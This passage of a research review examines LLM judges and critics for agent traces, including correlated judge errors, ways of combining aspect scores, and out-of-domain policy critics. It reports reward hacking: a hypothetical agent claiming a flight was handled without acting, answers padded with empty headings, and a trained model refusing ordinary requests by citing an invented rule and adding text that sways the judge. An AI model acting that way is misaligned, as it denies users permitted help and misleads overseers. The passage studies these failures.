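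A simple correlation between the five scores would overstate halo, because good essays tend to be good in several ways. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. A judge's residuals correlate if the essays it scores higher than predicted on one competency also tend to score higher than predicted on the other four. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average of these correlations.

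The judges averaged 0.264. The Portuguese essays had no comparable human scores, so the planned comparison used trained raters' scores on two sets of English essays. The raters averaged 0.148. The difference of 0.116 only just exceeded the preset margin of 0.10, and the judges and raters scored different essays in different languages with different rubrics.

After an independent reviewer questioned this, Sunkavalli had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to all the scores for each set. The result reversed:

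| English essays | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, the more halo-prone of the two human raters had at least as strong a halo as any judge. This doesn't establish that people are worse, because the values for the same human scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model was fitted to them alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it included the judges. They possibly rose because the judges greatly outnumbered the raters and so dominated the estimates of essay quality. A rater who thought better of an essay than the judges did would then have high residuals on every trait, which looks like halo. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, and notes that a clear negative result in the first comparison might never have prompted a second one.

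Sunkavalli also tested separate calls for each competency with six of the cheaper judges. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This looks like better evidence for separate calls than Li and Chaturvedi's results, but the two studies measure different things. Lower correlation between residuals doesn't show that the scores became more accurate, because separate calls can add independent random variation to each score, which lowers the correlation by itself.

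### Nine judges that count as two

Shared blind spots are easiest to measure when several judges answer the same question. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine judges from seven model families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 human annotators as correct.

Kohli recorded a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one, then correlated the judges' lists. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The effective number of judges is

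n = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where k is the actual number and r is the average error correlation. It follows from the earlier formula for the error variance of an average of critics: n independent judges would have the same variance as the k correlated ones. For this panel,

n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

Adding more judges helps little. Five judges with the same correlation r are equivalent to 1.95 independent judges, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 1/r, or about 2.6.

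The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Using models from different companies made little difference, and the highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Newer models have since replaced much of this panel, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar problem in a panel of ten open models, which counted as 3.51 models.

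### From one question to several aspects

Kohli's judges all answered the same question, but critics for different aspects answer different questions, so putting the correlation between their scores into the formula would be misleading. For three scores with a correlation of 0.95, the formula gives an effective number of 1.03. But if all three critics were perfectly accurate, the correlation would come entirely from faults that occur together in the traces, and a reviewer would still need all three critics to find the trace whose only fault is a forgotten flight.

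The correlation between errors still matters. Suppose a hallucination critic, a coverage critic and a policy critic each find 60% of the errors of their own type in traces that, like the refund trace, contain one of each. All three fail on 6.4% of the traces (0.4³) if their misses are independent, and on 40% if they always miss the same traces. To find out which case is closer to the truth, a team needs labels for every aspect of every trace and a record of where each critic was wrong. On sound traces, errors that coincide are an advantage, because fewer traces get at least one false alarm.

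Training critics separately may not be enough to make their errors differ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also compared two judges trained from Qwen models that differed only in their random seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models. At a correlation of 0.375, six general critics trained from different seeds would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent critics. To credit a gain to specialisation, a team would therefore have to show that six specialists beat the equivalent of two independent general critics rather than one.

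## How should the scores be combined into one decision or reward?

A team with separate scores for hallucination, coverage and policy compliance still has to decide whether to accept each trace. If it averages the scores, a trace that breaks a rule can still pass because its other scores are good. Flagging a trace whenever any critic gives it a failing score avoids this, but produces more false alarms. If the team also trains an agent on the combined score, the agent can learn to raise the score without doing better work.

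### Four ways to combine three scores

Suppose the critics score three traces from 0 to 1, where a low score means a likely error. The first is the original refund trace. In the second, the agent correctly declines the refund and moves the connecting flight, but never checks the customer's identity. The third is sound, but the critics' scores for it are not very high.

| Trace | Hallucination | Coverage | Policy | Average | Minimum | Product | Any score below 0.5? |
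|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original refund trace | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Identity check skipped | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Sound | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.22 | No |

The trace with the skipped check has a higher average than the sound one. A larger weight for policy compliance would correct this example, but no set of weights can prevent the problem for every aspect. The weights add up to 1, so at least one of the three aspects has a weight of a third or less. A trace that scores 0.2 on that aspect and 0.9 on the other two still averages about 0.67 or more.

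The product ranks these traces correctly, though very high scores can still make up for a low one. If the trace with the skipped check had scored 1.0, 1.0 and 0.3, its product would be 0.30, higher than the sound trace's 0.22. Products also shrink as aspects are added. Ten scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.35, so a threshold chosen for three aspects won't suit ten. Adding the logarithms of the scores ranks traces the same way as multiplying the scores, whereas FG-PRM's sum of +1 and −1 verdicts works more like an average.

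A good score can't offset a bad one if the scores are combined by taking the minimum, or if a trace is flagged whenever any critic objects. These two rules give the same yes-or-no decisions when all critics share a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, the minimum is below it exactly when at least one score is. Flagging lets each critic have its own threshold, which is useful because 0.5 from a coverage critic may not mean the same as 0.5 from a policy critic. The minimum is a poor way to rank flawed traces because it ignores every score but the worst. A trace with scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 gets the same 0.1 as the refund trace.

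A majority vote would be a mistake here, because only the policy critic looks for a skipped identity check. Suppose each critic finds 80% of the errors of its own type and wrongly flags 5% of traces that have none, independently of the others. A two-out-of-three vote would then catch the skipped check only about 8% of the time.

### How false alarms add up

As with the six critics in the earlier example, false alarms accumulate when any critic can flag a trace. If each of m independent critics wrongly flags a share α of sound traces, the combined rate is

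1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

If each critic wrongly flags 5% of sound traces, independently of the others, then 14.3% of sound traces will be flagged by at least one of three critics, and 40.1% by at least one of ten. To keep the combined rate at 5%, each critic can wrongly flag only about 1.7% of sound traces when there are three critics, and about 0.5% when there are ten.

The effect on reviewers is greatest when errors are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 traces are flawed and the critics together find 40 of them:

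| Critics | Sound traces flagged | False alarms | Correct alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 48 | 40 | 46% |
| Three | 14.3% | 135 | 40 | 23% |
| Ten | 40.1% | 381 | 40 | 9% |

With one critic, nearly half the alarms are real. With three, it is fewer than one in four.

The combined false-alarm rate is lower when the critics' mistakes overlap. It ranges from 5%, if all three always raise false alarms on the same traces, to 15%, if no two ever do. Suppose the critics give the same verdict on 40% of traces and judge the rest independently, so that their false alarms have a correlation of 0.4. The combined rate is then 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 14.3%, or 10.6%. This rate can't be calculated from the effective number of judges, which describes the error of an average.

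A team can guarantee that the combined rate of wrong flags stays within 5% without knowing how the critics' mistakes are correlated. With three critics, it is enough to keep each one's rate at or below 1.67%, a third of the limit. That is only slightly stricter than the 1.70% allowed if their mistakes were independent.

If the critics' mistakes overlap a lot, though, such strict thresholds give up recall for nothing. It is better to set the thresholds together, on held-out traces that played no part in training:

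1. Have every critic score the same sound traces.
2. Try different sets of thresholds and, for each set, count the traces that at least one critic flags. Keep the sets that flag no more than 5%.
3. Of those, choose the set with the highest recall on held-out flawed traces.
4. Measure both rates again on fresh traces, because the chosen thresholds partly fit accidents of the first sample.

The count in the second step already reflects any correlation between the critics. The 5% can be split unevenly among them. If a skipped identity check is especially harmful, the policy critic could have 3% and the other two 1% each.

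The sample has to be fairly large. If critics flag 10 of 200 sound traces, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. With 100 flags in 2,000 traces, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

### Training on a weighted sum

A reviewer needs a yes-or-no decision, but training needs a score that can rank several attempts. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, a model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. How the scores are combined therefore affects what the model learns.

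Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, train on a weighted sum. Their Dimension-level Reward Model (DRM) scores a whole trace on three qualities, rescales each score within the group of attempts, and adds them up:

| Score | Weight | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.1 | How probable the model found the words of its own trace and answer | The model's own probabilities |
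| Relevance | 0.2 | Whether the trace fits the question, any documents and the answer | An existing 8-billion-parameter model for ranking search results |
| Coherence | 0.7 | Logical consistency, fluency and overall quality | An existing 70-billion-parameter reward model |

Two of DRM's three scores come from learned scorers, but neither was trained specifically on errors in traces. The coherence score is close to a general score, and it has most of the weight. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B made several attempts at picking the better of two responses, and DRM chose among the attempts. The chosen attempt was right 78.57% of the time, compared with 78.55% using coherence alone, 67.17% choosing at random and 65.44% using confidence alone. With two other models, DRM's weighted sum and coherence alone were also within 0.2 points of each other.

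DRM looks better when used for training. For each question, Wang and colleagues had the model write 20 attempts and trained it to prefer the one with the highest DRM score to the one with the lowest. For comparison, they used an answer-only reward, which paired a random right answer with a random wrong one. The Llama model trained with DRM did better on all 19 test sets, by 2.8 points on average. However, the best and worst of 20 attempts make a much clearer contrast than a random pair, and DRM's pairs also reflect the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter model.

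The results with GRPO are less one-sided. On eight test sets, the Llama model trained with DRM alone beat the one trained on answers alone four times, lost three times and tied once. Adding the two rewards together worked better, beating the answer-only reward in 22 of 24 comparisons across three models and eight test sets. Scores for the trace therefore seem useful alongside a check of the answer, even if they can't replace it.

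DRM's advantage over PRMs has mostly been argued rather than tested so far. Wang and colleagues argue that PRMs require traces to be divided into steps, which is hard outside mathematics, and that they can miss errors that only appear across several steps. Their main experiments compare DRM with other training methods and a general reward model, but not with a PRM.

None of DRM's scores checks whether a trace applies a written rule, and one of the paper's examples shows why that matters. A user asks for a private person's home address, and the model must choose between a response that refuses and one that supplies an address. The trace DRM preferred rejects the second response mainly because the address looks invented. The trace picked by the answer-only method mentions privacy, but its argument is muddled and nearly ends in the wrong choice. A policy critic would need to identify which trace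 applied the rule.

### Rewarding the worst aspect

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization*, reject averaging for reasoning about images, where tidy logic can cover up an invented detail in the picture. Their system, MMS-PRM, scores each step on several aspects and combines the scores with a formula based on the worst one:

g(v) = −maxⱼ( zⱼ − vⱼ ) − ρ Σⱼ( zⱼ − vⱼ )

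Here vⱼ is the score on aspect j, zⱼ is the ideal score and ρ is a constant set to 0.1. The first term is the largest shortfall from the ideal. The second is a small penalty for all the shortfalls together, which separates traces that are equally bad on their worst aspect and limits the effect of one mistaken score.

With an ideal of 1 for each aspect, the trace with the skipped identity check gets −0.90 and the sound trace gets −0.52, so the sound trace correctly ranks higher. The original refund trace gets −1.12 and a trace with scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 gets −1.01, whereas the plain minimum gives both the same score.

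Despite its name, MMS-PRM has no trained critic. A prompted vision-language model acts as the judge, choosing criteria for each step and scoring the step from 1 to 10. A search then builds traces step by step, guided by the formula, and the model trains on pairs of better and worse traces from the search. The pairs also take into account whether the final answer was right. Lv and colleagues tested the parts separately on M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step questions about images:

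| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.4% |
| With scores for several aspects | 70.1% |
| With those scores and worst-aspect search | 73.6% |
| Full method, with training on pairs | 79.7% |
| Training on pairs without the search | 71.2% |
| Weighted-sum search | 75.3% |

Lv and colleagues conclude that the worst-aspect formula beats a weighted sum, but the table doesn't make clear whether the weighted-sum version also had the final training on pairs. If it did, the worst-aspect formula wins by 79.7% to 75.3%. Otherwise, the fair comparison is with the worst-aspect version without that training, which scores 73.6%, and the weighted sum wins.

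The starting point is also doubtful. The paper's main results give 75.7% for the same base model after ordinary fine-tuning, and 67.4% for a different, weaker one. Everything the full method adds after fine-tuning may therefore have raised the score by only 4 points.

With the same search budget and judge, worst-aspect search produced traces with higher lowest scores than weighted-sum search did. This shows that the formula works as intended, though only according to the judge that guided the search. Accuracy on M3CoT also rose from 74.1% with one criterion per step to 79.7% with an average of 4.2, which is some evidence for scoring several aspects.

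### CRYSTAL's multiplicative reward

Barrios and Jin (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, link the reward for reasoning to the answer. Their benchmark, CRYSTAL, has 6,372 questions about images, each with a list of reference steps. Step F1 combines the share of the model's steps that match a reference step with the share of reference steps that the model includes. The second share is close to coverage. A program matches the steps by the similarity of their text, so this reward doesn't use a critic either. The reward is

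- a + s × F1 if the answer is right
- λ × s × F1 if the answer is wrong

with a = 0.65, s = 0.35 and λ = 0.3.

A right answer with no matching steps still earns 0.65, although Barrios and Jin say that this reward prevents a model from earning a high score by guessing. An additive reward with the same weights would also give that answer 0.65. The two rewards differ only when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer with perfect steps earns 0.105 here and would earn 0.35 under the additive reward. For a guess with no matching steps to earn nothing, the whole reward would have to be multiplied by F1.

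The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO under four rewards:

| Training reward | Accuracy | Step F1 | Reference steps included |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.9% | 0.480 | 34.7% |
| Answer only | 44.3% | 0.429 | 30.8% |
| Additive | 44.9% | 0.426 | 28.4% |
| Multiplicative | 41.4% | 0.633 | 48.9% |
| Multiplicative, in two stages | 47.5% | 0.633 | 49.3% |

The multiplicative reward greatly improved step F1, but by itself it gave lower accuracy than the additive reward. The two-stage version did best on both measures. It trains on answers first, then adds the step reward, starting with easier problems. No run used the additive reward in two stages, so the schedule may explain the gain in accuracy. Both multiplicative runs also used a technique that removes conflicts between the answer and step gradients, which could explain some of the gain in step F1.

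A second experiment varied the weights on a separate set of questions. Raising the weight on steps from 0.35 to 0.80 lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 74.8% and increased the share of reference steps included only from 63.4% to 64.7%.

The matching program is lenient. Barrios and Jin compared the version used in the benchmark with a human annotator on 100 pairs of steps, deliberately including many borderline ones. The program disagreed with the annotator on 16 pairs, each time accepting a match that the annotator rejected. Training against a scorer with such one-sided errors rewards outputs that the scorer wrongly accepts.

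### How the training score can rise while quality falls

Any combined score only approximates the quality the developers want. Suppose a coverage critic gives credit whenever an agent writes in its trace that it has dealt with a request. The agent could learn to write "the connecting flight is taken care of" in every trace without moving any flights, and further training would reinforce this behaviour unless the developers changed the criterion.

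*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the data company Scale AI, measured this effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging each answer against a fixed list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to a different set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

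A constant difference in strictness can't explain these results, because it would keep the two curves the same distance apart. The stronger judge's errors could have changed as the answers changed, but the answers also point to a loss of quality. Late in training they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria such as "well organised" but contained little information. On the science questions, every late answer reached the length limit, so part of the fall may come from answers that were cut off.

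### Dropping criteria at random

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose is to leave out a random part of the list at each training step. All attempts at the same question face the same shortened list, so their scores remain comparable. If criterion k has weight wₖ, sₖ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, and mₖ is 1 when the criterion is kept and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σₖ mₖwₖsₖ / Σₖ mₖwₖ

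Leaving out criteria at random doesn't change which answers come out ahead on average, but it makes the reward noisier for an answer whose lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 0.6 before the reward is rescaled, one through a single criterion and the other through six criteria worth 0.1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, the standard deviation of the lead is 0.30 for the first answer and 0.12 for the second. Noise slows learning, so the model should be slower to learn a one-criterion trick than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proof.

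The table shows the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B. Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medical: best | Medical: late | Science: best | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the criteria missing, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 for the full list. Stopping near the peak would have given a better score than training to step 600 with either setting. Each condition had only one run, and with smaller models the better setting varied by subject. Leaving out 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none.

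Which criteria are dropped together also matters. If three criteria cover nearly the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group removes the whole requirement half the time, and this gave better results than independent dropping for every model size in both subjects. The opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria on which the attempts differ most, lowered the late medical score to 27.0%.

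These experiments scored answers against long lists of criteria, so the method doesn't transfer directly to three aspect scores. Yang and colleagues always keep at least three criteria, so there would be nothing to drop. A team could instead leave out individual rules within the policy score or individual requests within the coverage score. However, an agent that breaks an omitted rule would not be penalised at that step, and nobody has tested whether this is acceptable for strict rules.

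### When the stronger judge is fooled too

Yang and colleagues' measure of quality works only if the stronger judge is reliable. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case where it wasn't. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as critics to reproduce the scores from 0 to 9 that the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers to general requests. Some critics reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. The team then used the critics' scores to train other models.

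| Critic | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, score only, with criteria for each request | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasons first, no examples of the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasons first, trained on that reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasons first, trained on that reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

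Agreement did not predict the results of training, since two critics with an agreement of about 86 out of 100 led to opposite results. Detailed criteria did not help either, even though the reference judge had written them. A critic's score on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence that it will make a good reward.

The apparent success in the last two rows is misleading. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4B critic had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite a rule it had made up, and add text that led the judge to approve of the refusal. It did this in all of the roughly 100 answers they inspected. Changing the reference judge's prompt didn't solve the problem. The same model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 was the judge, ahead of several much stronger models of the time.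 The other two models trained this way scored lower on that benchmark.

A stricter combination rule, such as taking the lowest score, would not necessarily have prevented this, because the same text can mislead several critics at once, and the lowest score is still high if they all are. The invented rule is a particular danger for policy compliance, because a policy critic can't rely on the trace for either the rules or the facts. People still need to read a sample of the outputs during training to check qualities that no program can. Both the critic's score and the reference judge's were still rising when Liu and colleagues found the problem.

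## Do critics still work on new domains, rules and kinds of error?

A critic can do well on held-out examples and still fail in use, because those examples usually share their websites, rulebooks and labelling method with the training data. When developers withhold one website and change nothing else, trained policy critics lose only two or three points of accuracy. They do much worse on rules and runs from other teams. There is less evidence on hallucination, and most of it is indirect.

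A critic can fail on new material in two ways. It may stop scoring flawed traces worse than sound ones, or it may still rank them correctly while all its scores shift, so that the old threshold flags nearly everything or nearly nothing. A dozen or so labelled traces can be enough to reset the threshold, but they won't fix a bad ranking.

### What to hold out

An out-of-distribution test measures how a critic performs on something left out of its training. What a good score can show depends on what was left out.

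| Withheld from training | Example | What could still explain a good score |
|---|---|---|
| A domain | Train on shops and phone companies, test on airlines | One model wrote the errors in every domain, and the critic learned its style |
| A rule | Train without refund rules, test on the 3-hour rule | The training set had a similar rule, such as a 30-day limit on returns |
| An error type | Train on false times, test on false names | Both types share a clue, such as an unusually confident tone |
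| The model that wrote the traces | Train on Qwen's traces, test on Claude's | Both models make the same easy mistakes |
| Natural errors | Train on inserted errors, test on agents' own mistakes | Annotators noticed only the obvious mistakes |

FG-PRM's six critics did almost as well on natural errors as on generated ones, but DuaShepherd's shared model no longer outperformed separate critics when the solutions came from a newer solver.

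A developer with several domains can withhold each in turn from the training data. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the design. Each cell gives recall with the domain in the training data, then without it, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Critic (errors counted) | Airline | Shop | Phone company | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (hallucinations) | 82 / 79 | 80 / 78 | 81 / 75 | 3.7 |
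| Coverage (omissions) | 74 / 70 | 76 / 71 | 72 / 60 | 7.0 |
| Policy (violations) | 78 / 58 | 75 / 61 | 80 / 52 | 20.7 |
| General (violations) | 66 / 57 | 65 / 59 | 68 / 55 | 9.3 |

In this illustration, both critics find an average of 57% of violations in an unfamiliar domain, but the policy critic is much better in familiar ones. Its score therefore falls 11.3 points more than the general critic's, and comparing only the falls would wrongly favour the general critic.

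Leaving out one of three domains also removes about a third of the training examples, which could lower recall by itself. To control for this, the developer can remove the same number of examples at random from the training set of the critic that covers all three domains.

Fixing the false-positive rate in a new domain requires reasoning traces from that domain labelled as sound, which a team may not have when it starts work there. The team would instead use the threshold chosen on the training domains, so the developer should also report recall and false positives at that threshold.

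### Policy critics on unfamiliar websites

In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) ran a leave-one-out test for policy compliance. Their benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, has 59,997 pairs of a written policy and a log of an agent's actions on a simulated website. The logs list steps such as clicking a link or filling in a form, but not the agent's reasoning. The 733 logs come from five domains: a forum, a map service, a code-hosting site, a shop and the shop's administration pages.

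GPT-4o read the logs and wrote the policies, which people then edited. Another model, gpt-oss-120B, labelled most of the pairs by following human examples. When people relabelled 287 pairs, they agreed with 89.8% of the labels.

The team then trained a critic, PolicyGuard-4B, to read a policy and a log and decide whether the log breaks the policy. On the main test it was right 90.1% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the same model before training. Larger models did about as well with prompting alone, at 89.6% for Gemma 3 12B and 90.5% for Llama 3.3 70B.

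For the leave-one-out test, Wen and colleagues trained the critic on four domains at a time:

| Withheld domain | Accuracy on the four training domains | Accuracy on the withheld domain |
|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| Maps | 93.6% | 90.2% |
| Forum | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Shop | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| Shop administration | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Average | 93.3% | 90.8% |

The average drop was 2.5 points. The drop was about 2 points for the shop, its administration pages and the code-hosting site, and 3 points or more for the forum and the maps. The shop and its administration pages are closely related, and each was in the training data when the other was withheld.

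Wen and colleagues take the small fall as evidence that the critic did not rely on superficial patterns in the synthetic data. It is evidence against reliance on patterns that appear on only one website. But GPT-4o wrote the policies for all five websites, and one model supplied most of the labels, so any patterns these models introduced would carry over from one website to another. The team also added compliant examples by pairing logs with random policies from the same domain. A critic could learn to answer "no violation" whenever a policy concerns something absent from the log, and that shortcut would work on any website.

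The leave-one-out figures also can't be compared directly with the main test. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that correctly flagged violations made up about 46% of the withheld examples. Violations make up only 42.4% of the whole benchmark, so the leave-one-out test must have used a different mix of examples.

Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed violations from false alarms. Wen and colleagues examined 1,091 mistakes on the main test, and 90.3% were missed violations. If violations make up 42.4% of that test too, the critic finds about 81% of them and wrongly flags about 1.5% of compliant logs. Common misses included confusing a click on a text box with typing in it and overlooking a missing final confirmation.

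### How the same critic does on another team's rules

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, tested PolicyGuard-4B on rules it had not seen. Their dataset, PolicyGym, comes from simulated applications with working databases and ten families of rules, such as spending limits, forbidden hours and a ban on opening other people's records. The team built each test case in four stages:

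1. A model writes a request that should lead to a violation or to a permitted action.
2. An agent that has not seen the policy proposes tool calls.
3. The simulated application carries out the calls.
4. A program checks the rule, and a person reviews the label.

Every call that breaks a rule in the test uses a permitted tool, so a critic can't succeed by memorising a list of forbidden tools. It has to check the amount, the date or the record.

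The table covers the larger of the two PolicyGym tests, which has 1,070 episodes. The last column is d′, which allows for differences in threshold and was calculated for this report from the two rates.

| Critic | Violating calls flagged | Compliant calls flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 66.2% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| GPT-6-luna, prompted | 86.2% | 15.3% | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 91.4% | 9.2% | 2.7 |
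| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 96.7% | 6.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on PolicyGym | 96.8% | 5.3% | 3.5 |

PolicyGuard-4B's recall is about 15 points lower than on its own benchmark. The model normally judges whole logs, but the format doesn't explain the drop, because recall was still only 67.3% when it read a summary of all the actions. A strict threshold for raising alarms is part of the reason. The model's d′ is between those of the two commercial models, and it raises far fewer false alarms than either. Recall alone would therefore give the misleading impression that training had made the critic much worse than a prompted judge.

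The prompted Qwen3-14B did better than all three, perhaps because its prompt required it to name the relevant clause and the evidence before deciding. Training added little to its ability to distinguish violations from compliant calls. It mostly made the model block suspicious calls more often instead of asking for verification. If only blocks count, the share of violating episodes that got through fell from 19.6% to 8.2%, while the share of compliant episodes it blocked rose from 3.6% to 7.5%. If requests for verification also count as blocks, the share of violating episodes that got through was 3.2% before training and 3.0% after.

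Shang and colleagues call the smaller PolicyGym test, with 304 episodes, "out-of-domain" because its scenarios come from groups absent from the training data. Their trained critic let through 7.9% of violating episodes on this test, about the same as on the larger one. But both tests use the same ten rule families and the same simulated world, so the result shows transfer only to new scenarios. Shang and colleagues say that it does not establish generalisation to new kinds of policy.

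### Two tests outside PolicyGym

The trained Qwen3-14B critic was also tested on VIOLA, a separate benchmark of runs in which several agents work together, each with its own policies. The test used 114 runs, 96 with a violation and 18 without. The critic checked about 15 calls per run and reviewed its own objections. It flagged a run if it confirmed at least one objection.

| Critic | Violating runs missed | Compliant runs flagged | F1 |
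|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 26 of 96 | 11 of 18 | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on PolicyGym | 18 of 96 | 12 of 18 | 83.9% |
| Flag every run | 0 of 96 | 18 of 18 | 91.4% |

Training helped the critic find eight more violating runs, with one more false alarm. Neither version is much use, because flagging every run gives a higher F1. The critic flagged two-thirds of the compliant runs, but there were only 18 compliant runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 84%.

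The high rate of wrongly flagged runs doesn't have to mean the critic fails on individual calls, because false alarms add up over calls just as they do over critics. With 15 independent checks per run, a critic that wrongly flags 7% of calls would flag 66% of compliant runs. On PolicyGym, the critic wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of calls. A critic can therefore keep roughly the same error rate per call and still become unusable when a team moves it from short episodes to long ones.

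Shang and colleagues note that they designed the program that fits VIOLA's runs to the critic while looking at half of the 114 runs, so the combined result doesn't come from entirely unseen data.

In a small pilot of 180 cases, another model simulated the tools' responses. Without further training, the critic missed 2 of 90 violations, while the prompted version missed 18. But the critic wrongly blocked 43 of 90 compliant calls, compared with 31 for the prompted version.

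### When the labels depend on missing information

Shang and colleagues also checked PolicyGuardBench's test rows. They found only 4,640 of 12,000 where the log and the website's details were enough to decide whether the agent complied, and where that decision matched the benchmark's label. In 207 others, the visible information supported the opposite label, and many of the rest lacked the facts needed to decide.

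The untrained Qwen3-14B matched 96.6% of the labels on the decidable rows, using a prompt that the team had adjusted after seeing results on the benchmark. Its totals imply that it also matched about 87% of the labels on the other rows. If those rows can't be decided from Qwen3-14B's input, it must often be making the same guesses as the model that labelled them.

This could help explain why withholding a website from training lowers PolicyGuard-4B's performance so little. A model that learned, for example, to assume compliance when the log lacks evidence would do equally well on map and forum sites, but it would fail with an airline that treats an unrecorded identity check as a violation. A developer could check this explanation by repeating the leave-one-out test on only the rows where the log contains enough information to judge compliance.

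### A trained detector and a prompted judge on airline rules

*Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to detect policy violations in conversations. The first is DynaGuard-8B, a critic that other researchers trained on a large set of dialogues and written policies. The second is GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, prompted to act as a judge. The third is the paper's own method, which doesn't update any model's parameters.

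Their method measures how unusual a conversation looks inside a language model:

1. GPT-4o writes pairs of compliant and violating replies for each group of rules.
2. A small model such as Qwen2.5-7B processes the compliant ones, and the team records its activations x, the internal numbers at the last word.
3. From these, they calculate the mean μ and a matrix W that gives the compliant examples the same spread in every direction. This rescaling is called whitening.
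4. A new conversation gets the score s = ‖W(x − μ)‖, its distance from the typical compliant example.
5. The critic flags the conversation if s exceeds a threshold chosen on a few labelled examples.

On DynaBench, the benchmark that accompanies DynaGuard, whitening reached an F1 of 86.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 73.1% for DynaGuard-8B and 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini. The team then tested all three on 1,000 synthetic airline dialogues, using the airline rules of τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench. Whitening still did best, while DynaGuard-8B generalised poorly and GPT-4o-mini gave steadier but moderate results.

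The methods ranked differently on real runs by airline agents, which include tool calls and failed actions. The prompted judge had the highest F1, and DynaGuard-8B again did poorly. Whitening had an F1 of 67% at the threshold chosen beforehand. Flagging every run would have given the same F1, because half of the runs contained a violation.

Whitening's original threshold did not transfer, but the method kept most of its ability to rank the runs. Its AUC was 0.87, meaning a randomly chosen violating run had an 87% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen compliant one. A new threshold based on about 14 labelled runs raised its F1 to 86%, above the judge's.

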